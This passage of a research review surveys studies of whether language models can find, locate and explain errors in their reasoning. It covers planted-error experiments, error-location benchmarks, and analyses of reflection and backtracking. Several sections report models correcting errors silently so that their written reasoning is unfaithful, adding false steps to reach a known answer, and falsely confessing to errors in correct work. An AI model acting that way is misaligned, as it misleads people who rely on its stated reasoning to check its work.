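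Chen and colleagues conclude that the models can check the claim but have not learned to treat a line of their own reasoning as something they can reject. That would explain the results, but so would a habit of objecting to anything in a memory block. Every copied claim was wrong, so a model with that habit would have scored 100%. Chen and colleagues note that they did not test correct claims. Copying a claim also singles it out, so the large gains show that a model can reject a wrong claim once someone has pointed to it. The baseline rates are more relevant to unaided diagnosis, but they probably understate how often a model would name such errors in general, because they come from problems on which it had already failed to correct the claim.

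The paper also argues that "Wait" is incidental, because adding it to the user message didn't help. This doesn't contradict Tsui's result, since Tsui put the word in the model's own text.

Training a model to reason seems to help it name the claim, though not equally for every model. DeepSeek-R1 named and rejected the claim in all 57 trials of a small additional check, but Qwen3-30B did so in only about half of its baseline cases.

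### Planted errors in reasoning models

Models can also recover from a planted error in the middle of an answer, without being told to check their work or receiving a new message. In *Language Models can perform Single-Utterance Self-Correction of Perturbed Reasoning*, Silver, Sun and colleagues (2025) cut off each solution after 100 tokens, had another model introduce a mistake, and let the original model continue. DeepSeek-R1 solved 96% of GSM8K problems normally and 89% with the introduced mistake. QwQ 32B Preview, an early reasoning model, fell from 95% to 66%, Llama 3.3 70B from 96% to 43%, and the small model Command R7B from 88% to 11%.

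The wording around the error mattered too. When a different model had written the opening, DeepSeek-R1 still solved 87% of the problems, but QwQ solved only 24%. Silver and colleagues suggest that QwQ's self-checking depends on continuing text in its own style. This is a problem for any experiment that plants an error, because the altered text is not entirely the model's own.

The grader checked only final answers, so the study doesn't measure how often the diagnoses were accurate, though some of its examples are. In one problem, a building has 15 floors with 8 units each, and three quarters of the units are occupied. The altered solution used 6 units per floor. Llama 3.3 70B calculated 67.5 occupied units, wrote that half a unit is impossible, and traced the error back to the number of units per floor. An accurate correction of the half bag would also work back from a later symptom to the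 source of the error.

Another example is an especially clear silent correction. The problem asks for the combined weight of two people, and the altered solution read "125 pounds - 498 pounds". Gemma 2 27B completed the line with "= 623 pounds", which is the correct total, but left the minus sign in place, so the equation is wrong as written.

*RFEval* (Han, Lee and Do, 2026) planted whole arguments instead of single values. OpenAI's o3 wrote a flawed argument for a particular wrong answer to each of 7,186 problems, in subjects from mathematics and code to law. The researchers placed each argument at the start of a model's thinking and let the model continue, testing 12 open reasoning models this way. A judge model then recorded which answer each part of the output supported: the planted argument, the reasoning that followed, any explanation, and the final answer. If the supported answer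 changed from one part to the next, the output counted as consistent only when the model had pinpointed what was wrong with the earlier part.

By the study's full definition, 49.7% of outputs were unfaithful, mostly because they were inconsistent after the planted argument. The average share of faithful outputs was lowest in code (24%) and mathematics (28%) and highest in legal questions (70%). Han and colleagues attribute the low scores to silent corrections. A mathematical solution can't reach the right result with a wrong step in it, so the model has to correct for it, and it often does so without mentioning the flaw.

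The break came at different points in different model families. The gpt-oss models and Magistral-Small often changed course as soon as the planted argument ended, without identifying what was wrong with it. In the Qwen and DeepSeek-R1 families, the new reasoning more often supported one answer while the explanation or final answer gave another. In such a trace, the model appears to accept the error but then gives an answer that doesn't depend on it.

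A model that accepts the flawed argument and follows it to the wrong answer counts as faithful, because its text is consistent. The 49.7% figure is therefore not the share of flaws that models failed to name. The definition of faithfulness also requires the planted argument to change either the conclusion of the reasoning or the final answer, compared with a run without it. Under this requirement, taken literally, a model that correctly names the flaw and returns to its original answer would count as unfaithful, even though that is the best response for error diagnosis.

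The same quirk makes a finding about training harder to interpret. Adding reinforcement learning after training on worked examples lowered the score from 60% to 46% in MiMo-7B and from 61% to 51% in Olmo-3-7B. Han and colleagues suggest that rewarding correct answers does nothing to encourage a coherent trace. That is plausible, but a model would also score lower if it had only become better at returning to its original answer.

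Reasoning models also sometimes keep a planted error even as they write out correct steps that contradict it. In *Process or Result?*, Cui, Hooi and colleagues (2025) changed one digit of the final product in DeepSeek-R1's correct multiplication of 38,697,082 by 4,133,991. They gave the altered text back to the model with the problem, presenting it as the model's previous thought. The model redid the multiplication and correctly reached the last step, 159,973,350,017,180 + 38,697,082. The sum is 159,973,388,714,262, but the model wrote the altered figure, 159,973,389,714,262.

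The wrong figure here was in the user's message. The models in Tsui's study were much better at correcting errors placed there, but that placement doesn't guarantee a correction. The tests used only six word problems and a handful of long additions and multiplications. On the word problems, DeepSeek-R1 adopted every altered result and o3-mini adopted none.

### Silent corrections in unedited solutions

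If models so often recover silently from planted errors, they might do the same with their own. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues, 2026) looked for this in five models without extended reasoning, using about 23,000 mathematics and physics problems. A judge model searched the correct solutions for mistakes that a later step fixed without acknowledgement. It flagged between 0% and 2.1% of these solutions, depending on the model and problem set.

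In one problem, Raj has eaten 70 bananas and has twice as many left in his basket. GPT-4o called the number left y and wrote y = 2 × y, which is true only if y is zero. Two steps later it wrote y = 2 × 70 = 140 and continued correctly, without mentioning the earlier equation.

Arcuschin and colleagues report this as a negative result because they could attribute every silent correction they found to the models having seen the problems in training. A model that remembers an answer can reach it whatever its written steps contain. They acknowledge that the evidence for this explanation is thin. It consists mainly of models reciting details of Putnam competition problems, which were not used in this search.

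Their low percentages don't conflict with the high rates in the planted experiments, because the denominators differ. Chen and colleagues put an error into every trace, whereas most correct solutions to easy problems probably contain no error. Suppose that 3% of a model's correct solutions included a real mistake and that the model fixed two thirds of those mistakes silently. The search would flag only 2% of solutions, even though the model fixed most of its mistakes silently. To find out how often models correct their own errors silently, researchers would also have to count the errors they correct openly.

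The judge's labels add some uncertainty. In a problem about throwing a javelin at a dragon whose flames reach 1,000 feet, Llama 3.3 70B wrote that the thrower must stand at least one foot beyond their reach. The judge called this a silently corrected mistake, although the statement is a reasonable, if unnecessary, remark about safety.

### What a planted error leaves out

A planted error is usually one that the model would not have made. Changing "5 × 16 = 80" to "5 × 16 = 90", for example, inserts a token to which a capable model gives a very low probability. When a model makes its own error, the wrong token was often a likely one, and whatever made it likely may still affect the model when it checks its work. Silver and colleagues suspect that this difference made their altered solutions artificially easy to repair. They propose planting wrong continuations to which the model already gives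 a high probability.

Tsui's results on natural errors suggest that the difference is large. When models saw their own uncorrected errors presented as the user's, they corrected only 4.3–10.8% of them. Tsui treats this as a minimum for the share of errors that the models had the knowledge to catch. The rest are ambiguous, since a model may have lacked the knowledge or failed again to use it.

Planted errors also differ from a model's own errors in the problems where they occur. Yee and colleagues and Cui and colleagues used only problems that the model had solved. This is a sensible way to test whether a model uses what it has learned. But a model's own errors are concentrated in problems that are difficult for it, where it may have no correct solution to compare with the faulty one.

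Planted errors also differ in kind from most of the errors models make unaided. Yee and colleagues examined 74 incorrect solutions that GPT-4 had produced unaided and found that only seven contained a calculation error carried through the later steps, like the ones they had planted. They take this as preliminary evidence that such errors occur naturally, but more than 90% of the failures were of some other kind. When a model misreads a question or chooses an unsuitable method, there is no single wrong digit for it to identify.

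Planted errors are often too easy to locate. In the experiments by Yee and colleagues, the model continued from a text that ended with the altered number. A model that always identified the most recent number as the error would have been right almost every time. A natural error may lie dozens of steps back, with later results built on it, and GPT-4's low recovery rate for repeated errors suggests that even one repetition makes an error harder to recover from.

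The method also can't test a model's explanation of how its error came about. Suppose experimenters change an overtime rate in the model's reasoning from 1.2 to 1.5, and the model continues "I misread the rate" and restores the correct number. It has located and corrected the error, but it did not misread anything, because the experimenters put the number there.

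## Tests that ask models to locate and explain their errors

Planted errors are easy to check, but they differ from the mistakes models usually make. Another approach is to collect solutions that went wrong without interference, establish where the first error is, and ask a model to find it. Some of these tests also ask what the error was. Because the model gives its diagnosis on request and in a fixed format, the diagnosis is much easier to score than a remark in the middle of a trace.

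### Finding the step

*LLMs cannot find reasoning errors, but can correct them* (Tyen, Mansoor and colleagues, 2023) reports the best-known early test. It uses 2,186 traces that Google's PaLM 2 wrote on five simple tasks, including sorting words alphabetically, tracking objects as people swap them, and closing nested brackets. In one trace, the model sorts four words and leaves out "hypochlorite" in step 4. The final answer includes the word in its proper place, so this is also a silent correction of an error that nobody planted.

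On four of the tasks, at least three people without special expertise marked the first mistake in each trace, and they agreed almost perfectly. The models did much worse. GPT-4 did best overall, naming the exact step of the first mistake or correctly reporting that there was none in 52.9% of traces. PaLM 2, which had written the traces, never scored above 25% across the five tasks combined.

Tyen and colleagues asked models to look for a mistake in a trace by naming a step after reading the whole trace, answering yes or no for each step, or reasoning about each step before deciding. The more output a method required, the more often the models reported mistakes in traces that had none. Tyen and colleagues suggest that each extra check gives a model another chance to object to something.

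The researchers then gave a model the true location of the mistake and had it redo the solution from there. Accuracy rose on all five tasks, and few correct answers became wrong. They concluded that models of the time could fix reasoning errors but couldn't find them.

Models may fail to find errors because they can't solve the problem, so Srivatsa, Maurya and Kochmar (2025), in *LLMs cannot spot math errors*, showed them a correct solution next to the faulty one. On grade-school problems, this raised GPT-4o's accuracy in naming the first wrong step from 54% to 64%. On harder problems, with about 13 steps per solution, accuracy rose only from 39% to 44%. Random guessing would have scored 18% on the grade-school problems and 10% on the harder ones.

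A correct solution may use a different method from the faulty one, which makes the two hard to compare line by line. Srivatsa and colleagues therefore also had each model rewrite the correct solution to follow the faulty one as closely as possible. GPT-4o's score rose to 49% on the harder problems, but the score of Qwen2.5-72B-Math, a model specialised in solving problems, fell from 45% to 19% on the easier ones. Qwen's rewritten solutions often kept the original error and added false steps later to reach the known answer. In one example, Qwen did the faulty step correctly when it solved the problem by itself.

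Where the models located an error also depended on its type. When a solution was based on a misreading of the question, they tended to blame a step well after the misreading, but they showed no such tendency with calculation errors. A plausible reason is that several steps of correct arithmetic can follow a misreading before anything looks odd, just as the steps after the wrong product in the crate problem looked normal until one gave half a bag.

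Studies disagree about how closely finding errors depends on solving problems. Srivatsa and colleagues found only a weak link between the two. *Is Mathematical Problem-Solving Expertise in Large Language Models Associated with Assessment Performance?* (2026) reports a strong link with exceptions in both directions. In two of its examples, a model failed to solve a problem but assessed someone else's solution correctly. But both solutions were correct, so a model that approved every solution would have given the same assessments.

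### Going back to the named step

Samanta and colleagues built a correction system in which models locate their own errors. They tested it on eight open models, with 3 to 120 billion parameters, using six sets of questions in mathematics, science and common sense. The model writes its solution one step at a time, with a single observation, calculation or deduction in each paragraph. The system then checks the answer against an answer key or asks the model to judge it. If the answer is judged wrong, the model receives its own steps as a numbered list and names the first one it can't justify, without solving the problem again. The system cuts the solution there, the model continues, and the cycle can repeat up to ten times.

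To score the locations, three Claude models independently picked the first wrong step in each failed solution. The reference was the step that at least two of them chose, or the middle of the three choices if all differed. All three chose the same step in 68% of cases, and their choices fell within one step of each other in 79% and within two steps in 86%. Since the three models belong to one family and may share blind spots, this agreement doesn't establish that the reference is right.

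A location counts as a success if the steps before it, which the software keeps, contain no error (a "clean prefix"). The named step must therefore be the reference step or an earlier one. A model could score 100% by always naming step 1, but the larger models' choices clustered around the reference step.

With numbered steps, between 36% and 90% of locations gave a clean prefix, depending on the model. In a comparison condition, the steps were joined into running text and the model had to quote the words where the error began. Only 17–67% of those locations gave a clean prefix. Samanta and colleagues conclude that discrete steps make errors easier to locate, but their appendix suggests that most of the gap comes from unusable locations. In running text, 26.9% of locations were unusable, for example because the quotation didn't match the solution, compared with 0.8% with numbered steps. Excluding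 these cases raises the overall clean rate from 47.5% to about 65% for running text, and from 65.5% to about 66% for numbered steps. On solutions where both methods gave a usable location, models with at least 14 billion parameters named a step after the first error 30% of the time in running text and 25% with numbered steps. Numbering probably helps larger models find the error, but it mainly helps models report a location that software can use.

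Continuations from a prefix without the error reached the right answer 2.7 times as often as continuations from a prefix that still contained it. Part of this difference may arise because models locate errors better in problems they are also better at repairing. One example shows the effect within a single problem. Qwen2.5-32B had to find the distance between two parallel lines and chose an unsuitable projection in step 3. When told that its answer was wrong, it attributed the error to step 4, kept the projection and got another wrong answer. It then attributed the error to step 3, switched to a different formula and got the correct distance, 7.

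When an answer key was used to check each answer, the whole procedure raised accuracy by 15 to 31 percentage points. This gain is weaker evidence of accurate diagnosis than it appears, because the procedure stops as soon as an answer is right. It therefore can't turn a correct answer into a wrong one, and it gives the model up to ten more tries when an answer is wrong. On multiple-choice questions, the model will sometimes pick the right option even if it restarts from the wrong step.

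Without an answer key, the model has to decide whether its answer is wrong. In the version shown below, it writes questions about the facts and calculations its solution relies on, answers them without seeing the solution, and compares the results. Samanta and colleagues also tested whether it helps to pass the model's diagnosis on to later steps. Normally, the system discards the model's remarks about the error. In the feedback version, the system gives the model its verification when it looks for the error, and both the verification and the location it picked when it writes the new continuation.

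| Model | Wrong answers it flagged | Right answers it accepted | Accuracy gain without feedback, in points | Accuracy gain with feedback, in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 3B | 54% | 76% | 3.1 | −0.4 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 35% | 90% | 1.1 | 0.0 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 52% | 90% | 2.2 | 1.9 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 46% | 92% | 1.5 | 3.7 |
| gpt-oss-20B | 79% | 91% | 8.1 | 15.9 |
| gpt-oss-120B | 85% | 96% | 12.0 | 22.2 |

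Feedback nearly doubled the gain for the two gpt-oss models, which were also the best at judging their own answers. For the smallest models it did nothing or made things worse, as one would expect if their diagnoses were often wrong. But besides a diagnosis, the feedback may include a correct value that the model worked out while checking, and the new continuation could copy it. The gpt-oss models are also reasoning models, and the experiment left their usual reasoning trace empty so that all the reasoning would be visible in the solution. Some of their gain may come from reasoning they would otherwise have done at the start.

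In *Credit Assignment with Resets in Language Model Reasoning*, Samanta, Magesh and colleagues (2026) trained models using the models' own judgments of where they went wrong. When the small model OLMo-3-7B failed a programming problem, it named its first wrong step, and the training procedure sampled four new continuations from just before that step. The researchers compared the named steps with those chosen by a stronger model, Claude Opus 4.5. In solutions that averaged 17 steps, about half of the named steps fell at or before Opus's choice. At least one of the four continuations succeeded in 28.7% of those cases, compared with 16.3% when the named step came after Opus's choice.

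Randomly chosen steps would also often fall early enough, so half is not impressive in itself. The training results are more informative. Restarting from random steps worked about as well as ordinary training, while restarting from the steps the model named reached the same pass rates two to three times as fast. The model's choices evidently contained useful information about where the solution could be improved, even though the judge rejected many of them.

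A wrong guess at an error's location can also do harm. Li tested three older models on their own wrong answers to grade-school problems. In separate prompts, each model judged whether its solution was correct, tried to correct it, and tried to correct it with its own guess at the faulty step as a hint.

| Model | Wrong solutions | Recognised as wrong | Corrected without a hint | Corrected with its own hint |
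|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Chat | 30 | 57% | 17% | 27% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 168 | 82% | 27% | 15% |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 148 | 10% | 29% | 13% |

Claude 3 Haiku corrected nearly three times as many errors as it recognised. A model can redo a problem and get it right without detecting its mistake, so a correction is poor evidence of detection. GPT-3.5 Turbo showed the opposite pattern, recognising most of its errors but correcting few of them. Some of that recognition may reflect a tendency to call any solution wrong. Li tested detection only on wrong solutions, so the rate at which models reject correct ones is unknown.

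Hints roughly halved the number of corrections for two of Li's three models, but DeepSeek-Chat went from five corrections to eight out of 30, contrary to Li's conclusion that hints hurt every model. Tyen and colleagues had found that giving models the true location of an error helps. Li's models supplied the location themselves, and Li doesn't report how often they were right. They may have named the wrong step, or the hint may have kept them on a faulty approach that a fresh attempt would have avoided.

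### Naming the mistake as well as the step

*MR-GSM8K* (Zeng, Chen and colleagues, 2023) also grades the model's explanation, because a model can name the right step by luck or for a bad reason. The benchmark contains 2,999 solutions that a small model wrote to grade-school maths problems and variants of them. About half of the solutions are faulty. The tested model judges whether each solution is correct and, if it finds an error, names the first wrong step and explains what is wrong with it. If the judgement and the step are both right, a person or another model compares the explanation with an expert's.

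GPT-4 Turbo located the error in 48.8% of the faulty solutions and nearly always explained it correctly when it did (46.3% of the faulty solutions). Llama 3 8B located the error in 29.1% but also explained it correctly in only 15.0%, so about half of its correct locations came with a wrong explanation. GPT-3.5 Turbo was in between, at 30.6% and 20.3%. These models are old, but the gap between locating and explaining errors is a good reason to distrust any test that scores only the step number, especially for weaker models.

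This scoring rule ignores explanations attached to the wrong step, even when they describe the mistake correctly. *Is Mathematical Problem-Solving Expertise in Large Language Models Associated with Assessment Performance?* includes a case in which a model's critique was right in substance but failed the test because it named the wrong step. A student reading that critique would probably have found the mistake.

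Later benchmarks extended the idea beyond school mathematics. According to the survey *Meta-Thinking in LLMs via Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025), MR-Ben has 5,975 questions in subjects such as logic, chemistry and programming, and models must find, explain and fix the error, such as an inverted ratio in one chemistry solution. *MMErroR* (2026), a benchmark for models that take images as well as text, also labels errors by type. On 200 of its examples, showing a model a faulty chain of reasoning barely improved its answers, and marking the wrong step helped a little. Stating the type of error helped most, particularly for the strongest models in the comparison. The benchmark supplied these labels, so the result doesn't show that models can diagnose the errors themselves.

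### Accepting blame for correct work

Models also explain errors that don't exist if the request implies that they do. In *Creativity or Brute Force?*, Han, Xia and colleagues (2025) gave several models pairs of solutions to hard brainteasers. Each pair had a correct solution by a person and a flawed attempt by OpenAI's o3, and the models had to use the correct solution to fix the flawed one. Han and colleagues looked for fault denial (insisting that the flawed solution was right), error misattribution (blaming the wrong part) and flawed corrections.

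The models rarely denied the fault but often failed to locate the exact error. Three of the six still produced valid corrections more than 80% of the time. A model that has a correct solution to copy from can produce a valid correction without understanding what went wrong.

Han and colleagues then swapped the labels and asked the models to correct the person's solution using o3's flawed one. More than 60% of the time, the models agreed that the correct solution was wrong, which the researchers call a false confession. The models very rarely defended the correct solution. The percentages are rough because only 14 flawed solutions were available. The "confessions" were also always about a person's solution, not the model's own.

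Yeadon, Juárez and colleagues (2026), in *The Answer Is Not the Argument*, found the same weakness in a larger study of much newer models. They collected 237 step-by-step solutions to difficult physics questions from GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, without planting any errors. Eight models then read the solutions, reported whether each contained an error and named the first false step. They did this without the correct answer in one condition, and in another they received it with a warning that a correct answer doesn't guarantee sound reasoning.

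Giving the models the correct answer raised the share of errors they reported by 30 percentage points in solutions with a wrong answer. It brought no detectable improvement in the 24 solutions that had a correct answer but a mistake in the reasoning. The models seem to have used it mainly to check each solution's final answer.

Yeadon and colleagues tested this by giving seven of the models 50 sound solutions, each with a wrong answer to the question presented as "known correct". The share of these solutions in which the models reported an error rose by 58 percentage points. In 83% of the new false alarms, the model placed the supposed error at a step inside the reasoning, although only the answer in the prompt had changed. When the "known correct" answer instead matched a solution's wrong conclusion, the models reported errors 39 percentage points less often than when they were given no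 answer.

Such a false alarm can look just like a real diagnosis, with a step number and an error. It may also be hard to refute, since specialists can disagree about such solutions. Yeadon and colleagues compared physicists' labels with labels from a debate between two language models. When both labels included a step, it was the same step only 51% of the time.

An explanation can also be reasonable without improving the model's judgement. In *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?*, Lee (2026) showed six models three handwritten answers to "What is happiness? Are you happy?" and asked them to match the answers to writers aged 17, 28 and 45. The 17-year-old's answer was the most formal. In most sessions, Lee then told the model the true ages and asked it to explain its guesses.

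DeepSeek V4 was the most self-critical model. Of its 114 explanations, 68 used a word such as "stereotype" or "stereotyping", and 108 began by thanking the user. Yet when the models saw the answers without any background, DeepSeek V4 had the lowest accuracy of the six (23%, compared with 33% for random matching) and the highest average confidence (88%). Lee concludes that the model that named the bias most fluently was also the most strongly influenced by it, and that such explanations are better read as a genre of plausible text than as a report of how the model reached its judgement.

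The comparison supports the first conclusion better than the second. In those sessions, DeepSeek V4 attributed the teenager's answer to an adult 38 times out of 42, so "I stereotyped" may well describe what it did accurately. It also had more mistakes to explain than the better models, but that can't fully explain its self-criticism, because GPT-4o was nearly as inaccurate and used such words in only two of 114 explanations. DeepSeek V4 also couldn't act on its diagnosis, since each explanation came after the guesses and nothing carried over to the next session. Lee proposes repeating the task within one session to see whether the diagnosis changes the model's guesses. For now, the evidence consists of three short texts and a word count, in a task with no steps to check. It does show that a model's fluent account of an error, written after someone has revealed the answer, doesn't indicate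 how well the model judges without that help.

### What the verdict gives away

In their main experiment, Samanta and colleagues told the model in the prompt that its final answer was incorrect and that at least one step therefore contained an error. They also told it to look for the origin of the error, not just where the failure became visible. A model that interrupts itself with "Wait, I made a mistake in step 3" has none of this information.

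The most obvious difference is that a model given the verdict doesn't have to detect that there is an error. It can't overlook a wrong solution or flag a correct one. It only has to choose a step, so it will sometimes be right by guessing. Figures from Samanta and colleagues allow a rough estimate of the effect. When told that its answer was wrong, Qwen2.5-14B named a step at or before the first error about 70% of the time. When it had to judge its own answers, it flagged only 52% of the wrong ones. If it located errors equally well in the wrong solutions it flagged, it would detect an error and place it early enough in 0.52 × 0.70, or about 36%, of its wrong solutions. For gpt-oss-120B, the same calculation gives 0.85 × 0.92, or 78%, compared with 92% when it was told. The verdict therefore helps some models much more than others.

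Telling a model that its answer is wrong also gives it evidence about the solution, because it can rule out that answer and look for the step that led to it. Much weaker cues can shift a model's judgement too. Zeng and colleagues added three worked examples to their prompt, two with sound solutions and one with a faulty solution. Claude 3 Haiku recognised 52% of the faulty solutions without the examples and 8% with them. Further tests with different mixtures suggested that the share of sound examples caused the drop.

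Requested and spontaneous diagnoses also differ in timing. On request, a model reviews a finished solution, in which an early mistake may have led to an obviously absurd result, such as half a bag. When a model diagnoses an error spontaneously, it is still trying to solve the problem and can use only what is in the trace so far.

When a model reports errors unprompted, it may mention only the ones that stand out, which may also be the easiest to locate. Tests that request a diagnosis also include obscure errors. A model could therefore score poorly on these tests and still be right about most of the errors it announces unprompted, while leaving many others unmentioned.

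## What unprompted corrections change

A correction is unprompted if a model makes it while solving a problem in the ordinary way, with no error planted in its trace and no request to look for one. To study many of these corrections, some researchers count second answers, others count changes of method, and others count lines that retract an earlier one. None of these is quite the same as a statement of what went wrong, so the counts need to be interpreted with some care.

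### Answers before and after reflection

Reasoning models often reach an answer, then keep reasoning and reach an answer again before they finish. Kang, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *First Try Matters*, used these successive answers to measure what the extra reasoning achieves. They collected 3,427 traces from each of eight models, ranging from 7 to 685 billion parameters, on five sets of mathematics problems. Another language model marked every line that contained a candidate answer, and a rule-based checker graded each answer. People reviewed 426 of the marked answers and accepted 94%.

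In this study, a reflection is the text between one candidate answer and the next. Over 90% of reflections kept the same answer, whether it was right or wrong, and usually less than 2% changed a wrong answer to a right one. The text after the first candidate answer accounted for 16.8–47.8% of the tokens, depending on the model, but raised accuracy by only 1.4 to 3.5 percentage points. The models reflected more on easy problems than on hard ones.

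The 2% figure understates how often models correct their wrong answers, because it also counts reflections that follow right answers and have nothing to correct. Suppose a model writes 100 traces with four candidate answers each, close to the average in the sample that people reviewed, for a total of 300 reflections. If 80 of the first answers are right, and the model corrects three of the other 20 without changing any right answers to wrong ones, only 1% of reflections are corrective and accuracy rises by 3 points. But the model has corrected 15% of its wrong first answers.

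The design also misses every repair that comes before the first candidate answer. If a model writes 5 × 16 = 90 in the crate problem, changes it to 80 on the next line and gets 17 bags, its first candidate answer is already right and the correction doesn't count. This is a large gap because, in every model, more than half of the tokens came before the first candidate answer. That answer also came later on harder problems, where there is probably more to repair.

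The study also does not record whether the model claimed to have made an error. A reflection can open with "Let me check that another way" or "I made a mistake in step 3", and either one counts as confirming the answer if the answer stays the same.

Kang and colleagues also tested what models learn from reflective traces. They trained two small models on traces that stopped at the first candidate answer, the second, and so on up to the sixth, keeping the total amount of text equal. Models trained on the longest versions scored 4.05 points higher on average than those trained on the shortest. Better first answers accounted for 3.75 points of this gain and later corrections for only 0.3. The researchers conclude that reflective training text mainly helps a model get the problem right the first time. They may be right, but the comparison again misses corrections made before the first answer,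 and a model that had learned to repair its errors early would also show better first answers.

### Changes of method

d'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro (2026), in *The Illusion of Insight in Reasoning Models*, looked for a bigger kind of revision, in which a model abandons one approach partway through a trace and adopts another. They trained small Qwen and Llama models with reinforcement learning. The tasks were mathematics, cryptic crossword clues and Rush Hour, a puzzle in which the player slides vehicles around a crowded grid to free one car. Every 50 training steps, the models attempted a fixed set of problems eight times at each of four levels of randomness, which produced over a million traces in all. GPT-4o then judged whether each trace contained a shift of approach. A trace could qualify only if it also contained a verbal cue such as "wait" or "actually".

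Shifts appeared in 6.31% of traces. In mathematics, traces with a shift were much less likely to end in a correct answer. This was also true of traces from GPT-4o, which the researchers tested for comparison.

| Model and task | Traces with a shift | Right answers without a shift | Right answers with a shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, mathematics | 2.65% | 32.7% | 14.4% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, crosswords | 1.22% | 9.6% | 20.1% |
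| Qwen2.5-1.5B, Rush Hour | 14.32% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, mathematics | 1.50% | 66.1% | 28.2% |
| Llama 3.1-8B, mathematics | 5.04% | 45.7% | 28.2% |
| GPT-4o, mathematics | 2.51% | 65.8% | 33.8% |

(The paper also tested DeepSeek-R1 but gives two incompatible shift rates for it, at most 0.25% in the text and 4.96% in a table.)

In the paper's headline comparison, which pools the three tasks, Qwen2.5-1.5B answered correctly in 2.57% of traces with a shift and 16.44% of traces without one. This is misleading because about five in six of the shifted traces came from Rush Hour, which the model almost never solved either way. The mathematics figures are better evidence that shifts accompany failure, but they don't show that shifts cause it, because a model has more occasion to change course on a problem that is hard for it. When d'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro adjusted for which problem the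 model was solving, the accuracy gap in mathematics shrank from 18.4 points to 8.3. The apparent advantage of shifts in crosswords shrank from 10.5 points to 3.3, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero.

Even among attempts at the same problem, a model may change course more often when the attempt is going badly. Suppose it shifts only in attempts that would otherwise fail, and the shift corrects a third of them. Traces with a shift would then be right 33% of the time, well below the 66% that Qwen2.5-7B achieved in traces without one, even though no shift made the outcome worse.

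The researchers also triggered reconsideration themselves by running each problem a second time with an added cue that began "Wait, we need to reconsider." Qwen2.5-1.5B's accuracy in mathematics rose from 32.2% to 40.6%, with larger gains where the model had been more uncertain. The second run turned 50,574 wrong answers into right ones and 23,500 right answers into wrong ones, about 23% of each group. Accuracy rose because the model had started with twice as many wrong answers as right ones. At the same rates, a model that was already right most of the time would lose accuracy.

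Like the "Wait" that Tsui appended to wrong solutions, the cue raised accuracy without saying where any error was.

### Early repairs and late clusters

Revision is far more common in models trained to write long traces. *The Shape of Overthinking* (Rezazadeh and Gholami Davoodi, 2026) studied 6,000 traces from Qwen3-8B, 100 for each of 60 problems from the AIME, an American mathematics competition for school students. The same model, with its reasoning mode off, scored each line for backtracking, or how strongly the line doubted, retracted or redid earlier work. The researchers had no human labels to check these scores against.

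With a fairly strict cutoff, roughly 80% of the traces with a right answer and 98% of those with a wrong one contained at least one backtrack. These shares are much higher than the 6% that d'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro found, partly because the models differ and partly because recalculating a single product can count as a backtrack, even without a new method.

Right and wrong traces differed more in when they backtracked than in whether they did. On the 2024 problems, the first backtrack typically came after about 2,500 words in right traces and 3,500 in wrong ones. In the last twentieth of a trace, fewer than 2% of lines were backtracks in right traces, compared with nearly 10% in wrong ones. Wrong traces also had more clusters of backtracks, averaging about four per trace compared with just over one in right traces. The study defines a cluster as two or more backtracks with no more than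 500 words between consecutive ones. Wrong traces also had more clusters in 11 other combinations of model and problem set.

An early, isolated repair is therefore no sign of trouble, but repeated late repairs often accompany failure. It is less clear whether these clusters of repairs reveal much beyond the length of the trace. On the 2024 problems, wrong traces had a median length of almost 15,000 words, against fewer than 6,000 for right ones. Discarding every trace longer than 10,000 words raised accuracy from 73.2% to 82.9% among those that remained, while a filter based on clusters reached only 77.8%.

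Backtracking in a failed trace can also be perfectly accurate, as one of the paper's own examples shows. The problem comes down to finding the smallest positive whole number m for which m⁴ + 1 is divisible by 17², or 289. The model tried numbers of the form m = 2 + 17t and derived the condition

15 · 17t ≡ −16 (mod 17²),

which means that the two sides must differ by a multiple of 17². No whole number t satisfies this, because the left side is always divisible by 17 and the right side is not. But a standard theorem, Hensel's lemma, guarantees a solution. The model noticed the contradiction and concluded that "our mistake must be in expanding (2 + 17t)^4 + 1."

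The model's diagnosis was right. The constant term in that expansion is 2⁴ + 1 = 17, so the right side should have been −17. The model had apparently lost the 1. It probably fixed the error too, since its final answer was 134, and 134⁴ + 1 is divisible by 17². But the correct answer is 110, the smallest such number, so the study counts the whole trace as wrong. Anyone who judged the diagnosis by the final answer would reject it, even though it was correct.

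### Errors that survive reconsideration

A model can also reconsider repeatedly without correcting the error that matters. *Thinking Traps in Long Chain-of-Thought* (Chen, Yu and colleagues, 2026) examined 484 wrong solutions to hard mathematics problems by four models. A judge model, which had the correct answers, looked for the earliest "wrong commitment" in each trace, meaning a false assumption, unjustified leap or improper simplification that narrows the later reasoning. In 89% of the wrong solutions, the model never abandoned such a commitment. The share ranged from 80% for the largest model to 93% for the smallest. Two people checked 100 of the judge's annotations and agreed with 93%.

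The definition of a wrong commitment leaves out minor arithmetic slips, so a wrong commitment is not quite the same as a first error. The 89% figure also doesn't show how often models recover, because the researchers started from wrong solutions and so selected traces in which recovery had failed or another error had intervened.

The judge's record of what the model did after the commitment is more relevant to stated diagnoses. It lists later passages in which the model openly doubted the commitment or a direct consequence of it but failed to correct it, tried a new method that still relied on it, or checked it and missed the flaw. This comes close to comparing a model's unprompted doubts with a known error. However, the judge listed at most three passages of each kind, and only those aimed at the commitment, so the data would not show if the model had wrongly blamed a sound step elsewhere.

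Chen and colleagues used the same procedure to prepare training data for a system that restarts failing traces. They dropped cases in which the judge's labels seemed inconsistent with the result. In 343 of 4,680 traces, the judge found that the model had explicitly corrected its commitment, yet the final answer was wrong. In another 406, it found no correction, yet the answer was right. Some of these are probably mistakes by the judge. Others may be silent recoveries, or accurate corrections followed by a second error, like the one that ended in 134. Dropping them makes sense for training a restart system, but they would be worth keeping in a study of diagnoses.

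The team also restarted traces from different points and measured how often the new continuation reached the right answer. With gpt-oss-20B, 17.5% of continuations succeeded when the team removed the wrong commitment and everything after it. When they kept the commitment and restarted from a later passage in which the model was questioning or checking its work, 6.7% succeeded, compared with 4.3% from random points. The doubts may have helped a little, but far less than removing the error.

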